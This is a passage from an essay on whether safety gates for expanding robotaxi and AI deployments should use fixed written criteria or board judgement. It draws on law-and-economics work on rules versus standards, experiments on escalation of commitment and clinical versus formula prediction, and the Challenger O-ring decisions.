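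The analogy is weakest for the people most likely to be hurt by a mistaken decision to expand. The operator's promises played no part in a road crew's decision to work in a closed lane. Their case falls under Kydland and Prescott's exception, since nobody's earlier choice depended on the later decision. The temptation also differs. A central bank that gives in gains nothing on average, because everyone expects it to. An operator that expands too early does gain passengers and revenue, and much of the harm falls on other people.

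Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain when their government is a greedy despot. Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it held even when everybody wanted the same thing. A company that wants growth both when it writes the test in March and when it reads the results in June is closer to the despot. Its preferences are consistent over time, but they conflict with the interests of the people its cars might hit. Asking it to commit early only makes it pick a lenient threshold sooner.

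One rough way to tell whether temptation outweighs the need for flexibility is to offer the company a binding penalty for breaking its own test. A company that worries it will later be tempted to break the test should be willing to consider the penalty. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the company may honestly expect large surprises.

*Central Banking as a Political Principal-Agent Problem* (Fratianni, von Hagen and Waller, 1997) considers central bankers whose ties to elected leaders conflict with the public's needs, and finds that independence and performance contracts work best. For a company that always wants to expand, an independent decision has to come from someone outside the company, such as a regulator, who does not profit from the launch and whom the company cannot dismiss.

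## When it pays to write the criterion beforehand: rules and standards in law

Even a company that isn't tempted to break its promises has to decide whether writing a criterion in advance is worth the work. Legislatures make the same decision whenever they draft a law, and scholars of law and economics have worked out roughly when the extra detail justifies the effort.

A law against driving too fast can take either of two forms. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates a rule with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour and a standard with a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable. The legislature settles the content of the rule before anyone drives. A court settles the content of the standard afterwards, when it decides whether this driver, on this road and in this weather, was going too fast. (Engineers also use "standard" for documents such as ISO 26262, which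 can contain plenty of rules in the lawyers' sense.)

Montana switched from a rule to a standard in the 1990s, when it dropped its numerical speed limit and told drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the change led to many lawsuits, and the state's supreme court struck down the law because it gave drivers too little notice of what they had to do.

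The hypothetical freeway operator's limit of two injury crashes in 4 million miles is a rule, while the alternative, requiring a board to find the residual risk reasonable, is a standard.

### What each form costs

The usual starting point is the work of Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is. A later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), uses pollution as an example. A government can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let courts decide later which ones those are.

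The list costs more to write because somebody has to study the chemicals first, but the government pays for the drafting only once, and the list saves money every time someone uses it. A dry cleaner can look up a solvent instead of guessing what a judge would think of it, and the judge can look it up too. Kaplow would therefore write rules for dry cleaning and car fluids and leave rarely used chemicals to a standard, since most of the situations a drafter could imagine for them will never arise.

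Ehrlich and Posner argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) that a legislature should consider the total cost. According to Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Ehrlich and Posner predicted that rules would be more common where people behave similarly.

A simple version of the total is

> total cost = F + n(c + e)

where F is the cost of drafting, n the number of decisions, c the cost of making each decision, and e the expected cost of error. For an expansion gate, e is the chance of a false go times the harm it does, plus the chance of a false no-go times the harm that does. Writing R for the rule and S for the standard, the rule is cheaper once

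> n > (Fᵣ − Fₛ) / [(cₛ + eₛ) − (cᵣ + eᵣ)]

provided that each decision costs less under the rule.

Suppose the freeway operator releases new driving software every two weeks. A written test would cost $2 million, mostly for studies to find thresholds that separate good releases from bad ones. Applying it costs $20,000 per release, and its errors cost another $60,000 on average. A one-page instruction to approve releases the board finds reasonable costs $100,000 to agree on, but each review then takes $150,000 of specialists' time. The board's decisions are slightly better, so its errors cost $50,000 per release. In total, the test costs $2 million plus $80,000 per release, and the board costs $100,000 plus $200,000 per release. The test is cheaper if it can be used for at least sixteen releases, or a little over seven months.

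| Decision | Written test (thousands of dollars) | Board's judgement (thousands of dollars) | Test is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software release | 2,000 + n(20 + 60) | 100 + n(150 + 50) | 16 releases |
| Opening another similar city | 3,000 + n(100 + 300) | 100 + n(600 + 250) | 7 cities |
| First freeway service | 5,000 + n(20 + 3,000) | 100 + n(1,000 + 2,000) | Never |

For the first freeway service, the test costs about $8 million and the board $3.1 million. The test would still cost more over a hundred similar launches, because its extra errors cost slightly more than it saves on reviews. Frequent use therefore favours a rule only if the rule is nearly as accurate as the judgement it replaces.

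### Rules that catch too much or too little

A speed limit of 65 prohibits driving at 70 on an empty road in perfect weather but allows driving at 60 in fog. Lawyers call the first fault over-inclusion and the second under-inclusion. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treated both as inherent in rules, because a rule generalises from typical cases and some cases are not typical. The operator's crash limit was over-inclusive when it counted three crashes caused by speeding drivers, and under-inclusive when it left out eight entries into closed lanes. At a gate, over-inclusion produces false no-gos and under-inclusion produces false gos, and both add to e.

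If the board could set the test aside whenever the result looked wrong, the operator would have paid $2 million for a test and still be deciding by judgement. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, argues that rules work by restricting the choices of whoever decides, and that sometimes they should. A rule restricts the board only if it sometimes leads to a decision the board would not otherwise have made.

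Case-by-case judgement can also be cruder than a fixed rule. Kaplow notes that a tax code draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. Nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a small case. Likewise, a board with an hour for each software release may consider fewer things than the engineers who spent a year designing the test, in which case the $50,000 in the example is too favourable to the board.

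### Which gates repeat

A rule suits routine software releases because there are many of them and they raise similar questions. A standard suits a first freeway service, or a model with a capability no earlier model had, because nobody has much experience to base thresholds on. For AI models, the test results are also often ambiguous.

New cities are in between. An operator that has opened nine of them by judgement can't recover what it spent on those nine decisions, so only the cities still to come count towards n. But much of the research needed to write the test was already done for the nine approvals. If writing it now costs $1 million instead of $3 million, the test pays for itself by the third new city. This assumes that the new cities resemble the old ones, but a first city with heavy snow is more like a first freeway than like the previous nine.

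The number of board meetings can also understate n. Kaplow warns against counting only the cases that reach a court, because a clear rule may let many more people comply without going to court. Engineers who tune a robotaxi's braking make hundreds of choices between two gates, and knowing what the board will accept would help them with each one. A criterion may therefore be worth writing even if the board uses it only once a year.

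One of Kaplow's qualifications weakens the case for rules at gates. His analysis is mainly about laws that guide people before they act and punish them afterwards. With a licence, he notes, the authority decides before the activity begins, whether the law is a rule or a standard. An expansion gate works the same way. Unlike a Montana driver, who could break the law without realising it, an operator that obeys its own gate can't put passengers on the freeway before the board has ruled. Advance notice therefore mostly helps people who have to plan, such as the engineers. But n still matters in choosing whether to settle an issue once for a whole class of decisions or argue about it every time.

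### How a standard hardens into a rule

Courts that apply a standard gradually make it more specific. Once a court has held that 80 miles per hour is unreasonable on a certain kind of road at night, later drivers and judges have something close to a rule. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule. Lawyers call this process "rulification", a word that appears in the title of Schauer (2005), *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*.

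A safety board's decisions also turn standards into rules, whether or not the board means them to. If it has twice refused a release because cars entered closed lanes, the engineers will not submit a third with the same fault. This can happen even without a formal ruling. In Kaplow's example, everyone knows that the court will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, so the study works almost as if it were the law. Likewise, a board that always follows the predicted collision rate has a rule, regardless of its published policy.

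Getting a rule this way takes little work, because the company only has to deal with cases that have come up. Kaplow sees little merit in waiting, however, because nobody has a precedent's guidance until a court sets it, and the court often knows little more by then than it could have known at the start. Commissioning a study is usually a better way to learn than hoping for an informative case. An operator that wants to know how its cars handle closed ramps could test them on a hundred staged closures before the board's first freeway decision.

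Some courts try to stop standards from hardening into rules. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes cases in which the US Supreme Court told lower courts to apply a standard in its open form and not to develop subsidiary rules under it. The reason, Coenen explains, is that a hardened standard can be over- and under-inclusive in just the way its drafters had hoped to avoid.

For a safety board, the worse danger is probably a lenient precedent. Suppose it once approved a release after two lane entries because both lanes were empty. A year later, people may remember only that two entries were acceptable. Written reasons would let a later board see that the empty lanes had mattered.

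Better computing could reduce the need for fixed rules. Law & Liberty describes a hypothetical app that would use past decisions to predict what speed a court would consider reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Drivers would get the notice that Montana's law failed to give them, and the standard would stay flexible. A similar tool could make the board's fiftieth review of a software release easy and predictable. It would be much less useful for reviewing a first freeway service, because it would have no past decisions to draw on.

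### How long a rule lasts

Detailed rules go out of date sooner than vague ones. "Drive at a reasonable speed" made sense for horse-drawn carriages and still does for cars. Fon and Parisi add this to the earlier analysis by treating the degree of detail, s, as something lawmakers choose. In a slightly simplified form, they maximise

> N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

where N is the number of times the law applies, V its value each time, ω the rate at which it becomes obsolete, F the drafting cost and C the cost of judging each case. More detail makes the law more valuable and cheaper to apply, but dearer to write, and the value of extra detail falls as ω rises. The best level of detail therefore goes up with N and down with ω. If both rise together, as in a booming field, the answer depends on which effect is larger. Software for robotaxis and AI models looks like such a field, since developers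 release more of it and also change it faster.

In the operator's case, suppose a redesign of the software makes the test useless after six months, or thirteen releases. The test then costs $3.04 million over that time and the board costs $2.7 million, so the test is no longer worth writing. But rules can be revised, as Kaplow notes about tax codes. If the engineers can update the test for $500,000 instead of starting again, the second six months cost $1.54 million with the test and $2.6 million with the board, which makes the test cheaper over the whole year.

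Fon and Parisi look for evidence in European civil codes, using the number of provisions as a measure of detail. The French code of 1804 has 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the law of accidents and other wrongs. They attribute the brevity to the industrial revolution, which made older rules about particular kinds of accident obsolete. By 2004, when accidents had become more predictable, a draft European code had 62 provisions on torts. Property law grew from 194 provisions in the French code to 442 in the German code of 1900, as the upheaval after feudalism settled.

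The pattern fits only loosely. Germany was industrialising rapidly in 1900, yet its code has six times as many provisions on torts as the French one. A count of provisions is also a rough measure, and with so few codes it is easy to find an explanation for each number afterwards. Fon and Parisi themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

Their model also implies that the harder a law is to amend, the less detail it should contain, which is a problem for anyone who wants criteria to be both detailed and hard to change. An operator that requires ninety days' notice for every change to its criteria should probably limit them to a few lasting rules, such as a ban on driving into closed lanes, and leave out the exact settings of its simulator.

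### What scholars of AI regulation conclude

The fullest application to AI is *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They contrast principles (roughly what lawyers call standards), such as a requirement that advanced AI systems be "safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test models under a specified protocol. They recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply and governments urgently build their own expertise. They expect regulation to become more rule-based over time.

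Seven assumptions support this advice, and most of them can be expressed in the cost formula. If the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are new, a rule will take a lot of work to write and will often be wrong. If regulators lack expertise and information, F is higher still. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed instructions for it, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. They also think, sensibly, that the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to the next. Regulators might need years of experience to set a threshold for dangerous persuasion, but they hardly need it to require companies to report serious incidents within a set number of days.

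Later work mostly supports the same view. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, argues for a regulator that can adapt its rules as the technology changes. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) applies Kaplow's distinction to copyright law and the design of language models. It favours standards while the technology's effects are uncertain, though it grants that rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity. Courts could use technical guidelines to make a standard more precise, but if the industry writes the guidelines, its largest firms may shape them to suit themselves.

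The work needed to write a rule also depends on who writes it. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a US agency that set criteria for certifying AI models would probably have to publish a draft and take public comments first, unless an exception applied, such as those for military matters or emergencies. A company can adopt a threshold in an afternoon. The public procedure is slow, but it lets people who might be hurt object to a lenient threshold before it takes effect.

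*Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a way to trace responsibility for harm done by AI systems, puts more emphasis on the problems with vagueness. It cites Kaplow's point that vague standards make compliance and judging more expensive and so discourage useful activity. That is only one side of his argument, since he also counts the cost of writing the rule. Judging would also be expensive under the paper's own proposal, because courts would need to appoint experts and developers would need to keep thorough records.

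### When the developer is its own judge

Kaplow's analysis assumes that whoever applies the standard tries to get the answer right. He leaves the misuse of discretion to a separate literature on how rules constrain officials, though he mentions that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs they impose on others. Misuse is too important to leave aside at a developer's own expansion gate, because the company writes the standard, collects the evidence and then decides whether it has complied, whereas a driver charged with going too fast does not judge his own case.

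Self-interest leads the board to approve more systems that it should refuse, which raises eₛ. The company also bears only part of the harm, so it gives e too little weight when it chooses between a rule and a standard.

Suppose self-interest raises the cost of the board's errors on routine releases from $50,000 to $150,000. The test then becomes cheaper than the board at the ninth release instead of the sixteenth. But if the company bears only a tenth of the cost of any error, the test doesn't become cheaper for the company until the fourteenth. So if the test would last for nine to thirteen releases, the company would keep its board, even though the total cost to everyone would be lower with the test.

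For the first freeway service, the rule is the better choice only if self-interest raises the cost of the board's errors much more, from $2 million to over $6.9 million. If a false go costs $20 million and accounts for all of these errors, its probability would have to rise from 10 per cent to about 35 per cent. That could happen at a company with investors waiting for a launch date, but it is a lot to assume of every company.

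The objection also applies to the rule, because the same company writes it and a lenient threshold also raises eᵣ. Self-judgement therefore favours rules only to the extent that the company is more honest when it writes them than when it decides individual cases.

A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer apply the standard. Schuett and colleagues recommend close outside oversight, and their case for principles depends on it, since they too assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. If a government adopted the principles but postponed the oversight, each developer would decide what "safe and secure" means for its own models.

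Outside judgement is expensive, and the developer will usually know more than the reviewer about what its safeguards cost and how well they work. For a rare decision, it can still be worth the money. Suppose self-interest has raised the cost of the board's errors on the freeway launch to $7 million, and a $2 million outside review would bring it back down to $2 million. The launch decision then costs $5.1 million in all, compared with $8.1 million if the company judges itself and about $8 million under the written test. Such a review would be too expensive to repeat every two weeks for routine releases. For those, it is cheaper to have an outsider examine the test once and then check the results against it.

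## Experiments comparing fixed rules with judgement

The choice between the freeway operator's written test and its board depends on how often each gets a decision wrong, but the error rates in that example are imaginary. Psychologists, marketing researchers and economists have measured real error rates, though for product launches, job applicants and medical patients rather than AI deployments. Some tested whether people obey a stopping rule once the results are bad, and others compared people's decisions with a formula's.

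### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a project after learning that it is going badly. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, which he circulated as a working paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in 1974 and published in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play an executive who divides research money between a company's two divisions. Half chose which division to favour in the first round, and the rest learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told each student that the favoured division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide a further $20 million.

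Students who had themselves backed a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups, including students who had inherited a failing division, gave the favoured division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since cutting off the division's funding would have meant admitting a mistake. A safety board that approved two cities may likewise find it hard to refuse a third when the evidence against it also casts doubt on the first two approvals.

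Replications of the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Safranek and colleagues found little sign of the bias among 365 people making decisions about advertising and product design. Escalation seems to be real in some settings and weak or absent in others, so not every board can be expected to behave like the students.

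### Rules that somebody else writes

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of reducing escalating commitment. Three worked best: having people set minimum targets and change policy if they missed them, making a bad outcome less threatening, and evaluating people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, report that of the other methods, asking people to list the pros and cons in detail did not help, and holding them accountable for the outcome made them commit more. A company that ties managers' bonuses to a successful launch may be holding them accountable in much the same way.

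The results on accountability are doubtful, though. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 study in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could but did not replicate the result. Because the study concerned accountability, it has little bearing on minimum targets.

A later experiment is more informative about targets because it compared rules that executives chose with rules that someone else had chosen. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports an experiment in which senior executives decided whether to continue a failing product launch. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop. In a control group of 41 executives, 14 (34 per cent) chose to continue, compared with between 45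 and 100 per cent in the other conditions.

| Help the executives received | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|
| A warning about uncertainty and possible bad outcomes | Little |
| A reminder of what else the money could do | Little |
| A stopping rule they chose themselves at launch | Little |
| A stopping rule somebody else had chosen | Second most effective |
| A new person to decide whether to stop | Most effective, by a small margin |

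None of the five removed the bias completely. The result for executives who chose their own rule is discouraging for a company that writes its own criteria for expanding a deployment, because the two situations are similar. Simonson and Staw did find an improvement when people set their own targets, but they measured how much money people committed, and a manager can cut a project's budget without ending it.

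### What a new decision-maker already believes

Biyalogorsky and colleagues studied why people continue with a failing product. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers the case of a company that had launched an emissions valve for large trucks. After two years, the valve's market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The company could expect to make more by selling the machinery than by continuing.

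Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 kept the product going. Whether someone had made the original launch decision mattered little after accounting for their beliefs about the product. People who had formed a high opinion of it at the start gave too little weight to the bad news, even if somebody else had decided to launch it. Appointing a new chair to the safety board will therefore help less if that person starts by reading last year's presentation in favour of the expansion.

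Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation to test the advice that different people should make the two decisions. They found only conditional support, and in one situation keeping the same person was better. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker*, presented the first decision as a real option, meaning a limited investment that gives the chance to continue or stop later. People who saw it presented this way took later bad news about a key event more seriously and were less inclined to persist.

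Expansion in steps suits this approach. The operator could put ten cars on one freeway to find out how they behave at road works, and say beforehand that road works will weigh heavily in the next decision. This commits the operator less firmly than a threshold would, but it makes the lane entries harder to dismiss when they happen.

### Just short of the threshold

A stopping rule can also make people more willing to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a version of the valve case and told some of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25 per cent. After two years, the product had 23.75 per cent. Of the students with the rule, 72.6 per cent voted to continue, compared with 50.8 per cent of those without it.

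In a second experiment, the minimum was 10 per cent and the product had 9.5 per cent. This time the instructions said the company should end the project if the product fell short.

| Market share | Who decided | Continued with the rule | Continued without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | The person who had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75%, minimum 25% | A new decision-maker | 68.8% | 35.5% |
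| 9.5%, minimum 10% | The person who had launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, minimum 10% | A new decision-maker | 56% | 25% |

The rule made no clear difference to people who had launched the product, but it roughly doubled the share of new decision-makers who continued. Liang suggests that the minimum replaced the company's more ambitious goal in their minds, and that a shortfall of a point or so looked easy to make up. The groups were small, with about 30 students each in the first experiment. All the results also fell just below the minimum, and students might well have dropped a product that missed it by ten points.

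These students could break the rule just by voting to continue. The freeway operator's board would be in the same position if the cars had three injury crashes against a limit of two and the board could still approve the expansion. Someone would be bound to point out that the cars had nearly met the limit. This is another reason to give someone outside the board the power to grant waivers.

### Formulas, experts and broken legs

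When a rule helped in these experiments, it did so by restraining people who wanted to continue. A formula might also be more accurate than an expert who has no stake in the answer, a possibility the American psychologist Paul Meehl raised in a 1954 book. He contrasted clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information informally, with mechanical prediction, in which an equation or table combines the information and everyone who uses it gets the same answer.

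Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies that compared the two and found that the mechanical method was nearly always at least as accurate. A meta-analysis that William Grove and other colleagues published in 2000 found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The usual advantage of a formula is therefore modest, but a formula is also cheap to use and isn't affected by fatigue.

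Waymo's board uses the clinical method in this sense, because it combines the results on its twelve criteria without a formula. The research gives the board some reason to calculate a simple score as well, if only to see when its decision differs from the score and ask why.

Meehl also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. An equation predicts that a professor will go to the cinema in a given week, and it is usually right. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is too rare to show up in the data behind the equation, other people can confirm it, and it almost certainly means he will stay at home.

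The eight entries into closed lanes come close to being a "broken leg", a fact outside the rule that justifies overriding it. The crash count doesn't include them and the cars' logs record them, although nobody knows exactly how much they add to the risk. A board member's feeling that the cars have been driving more smoothly lately doesn't qualify, because any real improvement should already appear in the measurements.

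Overruling a formula too readily reduces accuracy. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and a board overrules it in ten. If the board picks those ten no better than chance, it corrects two mistakes and reverses eight correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 74 per cent. The board has to be right in five of the ten to keep accuracy at 80 per cent.

That calculation treats both errors as equally bad. If a false go does four times as much harm as a false no-go, a board breaks even when it is right in one of every five cases where it changes a go to a no-go, but it has to be right in four of every five where it changes a no-go to a go. This is another argument for letting the board refuse a system that has met its floors, but not approve one that has missed them.

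### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, final version 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied what happens when managers overrule a hiring test. They followed 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after only 99 days and spent some of that time in paid training.

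The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, the 445 managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions mostly because they noticed something useful in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

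Exceptions also reduced the benefit of the test. The estimates imply that new workers stayed about 9 per cent longer at locations where exceptions were one standard deviation above average, and about 45 per cent longer where they were one standard deviation below.

Hoffman and colleagues could also check some exceptions more directly, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired that person in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one, and yellows passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. For greens passed over in favour of yellows, the difference was only 4 per cent and could easily be chance. At the six firms with figures for output per hour, there was no sign that managers had traded length of service for speed.

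The researchers did not assign discretion at random. They also had no record of job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after all the green ones had turned the manager down would look like an exception. The result held when they included only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. They also warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for those who have useful private information. The average gain of 25 per cent came at firms whose managers were free to ignore the test, so it does not support removing managers altogether.

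### From valves and call centres to a first expansion

The findings about who writes a rule and who applies it probably carry over best to expansion gates, because they concern how people treat bad news about a project they believe in. There is little reason to think robotaxi executives handle such news better than valve executives. For the freeway launch, the findings support having someone outside the project set the floors and having people who did not plan the expansion make the decision.

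But the product experiments measured only one kind of error, which was continuing a launch that should have been stopped. The researchers designed each failing launch so that stopping was the right answer, so a method that made executives abandon every product, good or bad, would have got a perfect score. An operator therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how many safe expansions a strict rule would block. The experiments also mostly put one person in charge of an invented company, with no real money to lose, whereas a safety board is a group whose employer may have spent a great deal on the launch.

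A board's past mistakes can also affect its judgement. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one too early had different effects on how far the managers escalated their commitment next time. A board that has just had to recall its cars may therefore read the same evidence differently from one that has just held back a safe release. A fixed threshold doesn't change after a mistake, which is an advantage unless the mistake showed that the threshold was wrong.

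Formulas lose much of their advantage in a first expansion. The company that sold the hiring test could compare applicants' answers with how workers later performed, and most workers left within months. Before its first freeway launch, the operator has no such record for setting a formula's weights. Hoffman and colleagues themselves expect managers' judgement to be worth more in complex work, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information not found in CVs and other numerical measures.

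Routine software releases are more like hiring, because some results come quickly. But an operator with 26 releases a year whose board overruled the test for one release in ten would need more than eleven years to collect 30 overrides. It could learn faster from frequent events such as hard braking or wrong lane entries, if those events predict serious crashes. It could also keep driving cars with some of the releases the board had refused, with employees aboard, to see whether the refusals were right, much as the hiring study followed applicants whom managers had first passed over.

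## Expansion under commercial and schedule pressure

Official inquiries into real accidents show what happened to safety criteria in organisations that, unlike the executives in the product experiments, had customers waiting and launch dates to keep. These inquiries allow a rough test of the common claim that an undefined standard will shift towards whatever the schedule requires. NASA in the 1980s was trying to fly its space shuttles more often, Uber in 2017 was taking staff out of its self-driving test cars, and Cruise in 2023 was adding robotaxis and cities.

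### The booster joints on Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Each booster was a stack of steel segments built by the contractor Morton Thiokol, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep the burning gas in.

NASA had a written criterion that the joint did not meet. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), in 1977 NASA required systems of this kind to be able to survive one failure. Tests from that year onwards showed that the joint opened slightly when the motor fired, so the second ring might not seal if the first one leaked. NASA accepted this in December 1982 and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. In March 1983, a week before the next flight, Michael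 Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, waived the requirement. Two other NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied.

Hot gas was also eroding the rings, although neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected it to reach them. On the second shuttle flight it burned 0.053 inches off one. When more damage appeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring was damaged too, but it held.

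Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Despite this definition, Mulloy could waive the constraint himself, and he did so for every flight that followed. When the Commission asked him what a constraint meant, he described a duty to present the latest data at the flight readiness review and show that the earlier reasoning still held.

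He continued because he believed that the failed ring had been faulty from the start and that a leak check at higher pressure would catch the next faulty one. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from the gas. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage had already risen from 12 to 56 per cent after one increase in pressure, and it reached 88 per cent after the next.

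The Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight. The officials who gave final approval for launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the level above. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to help close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo requesting closure while his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy said that the listing was a mistake and that the constraint was still in force but had been waived.

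Mulloy had imposed the constraint on the nozzle joint, where the worst erosion had occurred, but Challenger was lost through a field joint, one of the joints between the segments. Even if nobody could have waived the constraint, it would have saved the crew only by grounding the whole fleet.

### The temperature limit that nobody had written

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a gap. In a Thiokol bench test at 50°F, an O-ring that had lost contact with the metal had still not regained it after ten minutes. That evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight.

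NASA's launch commit criteria did not include the temperature of the joints. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might then have to wait until April to launch. His objection had some merit. An engineer who sets a limit after seeing the forecast already knows whether the launch is likely to meet it. Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and no one had shown that the rings would fail at that temperature.

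Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy answered that the range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours however cold the air was. The specification gave a precise range but left room to argue about which temperature it applied to.

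The Rogers Commission describes how the burden of proof then shifted. In a normal review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. That night NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to fly. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify the danger. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Its senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The Commission's chapter on safety notes that nobody had thought to invite anyone from NASA's safety staff.

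The same organisation, under the same pressure, dealt with several other conditions within about a day:

| Condition | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswinds at the launch site, 27 January | Firm | NASA postponed the launch by a day |
| Seas where ships would recover the boosters | Advisory | Conditions were outside the limit, and NASA went ahead |
| Motor temperature | 40 to 90°F, meaning disputed | NASA applied it to the propellant and went ahead |
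| Joint temperature | None | NASA launched with the joint at about 31°F |
| Temperature of the booster's surface | None | An inspection team measured about 8°F in one place and did not report it |

Only the firm limit delayed the launch. Different people made the decision in each row, under much the same deadline. NASA's mission management team postponed the launch because of the wind, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, accepted the rough seas. Mulloy, his colleagues and Thiokol's managers settled the question of joint temperature without telling Aldrich. The comparison therefore suggests that a firm limit helps, but it cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of who was deciding. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if the criteria had included a 53°F limit. He was probably right, since NASA had just given up a launch day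 because of wind, though such claims are easy to make after a disaster.

The schedule pressure on NASA before the Challenger accident is well documented. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, had struggled to fly nine in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, a tired shift lost a large amount of liquid oxygen from another shuttle minutes before its planned liftoff. The link between the schedule and the decision to launch Challenger is less direct. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer", but Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

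### Rule-breaking or rule-following?

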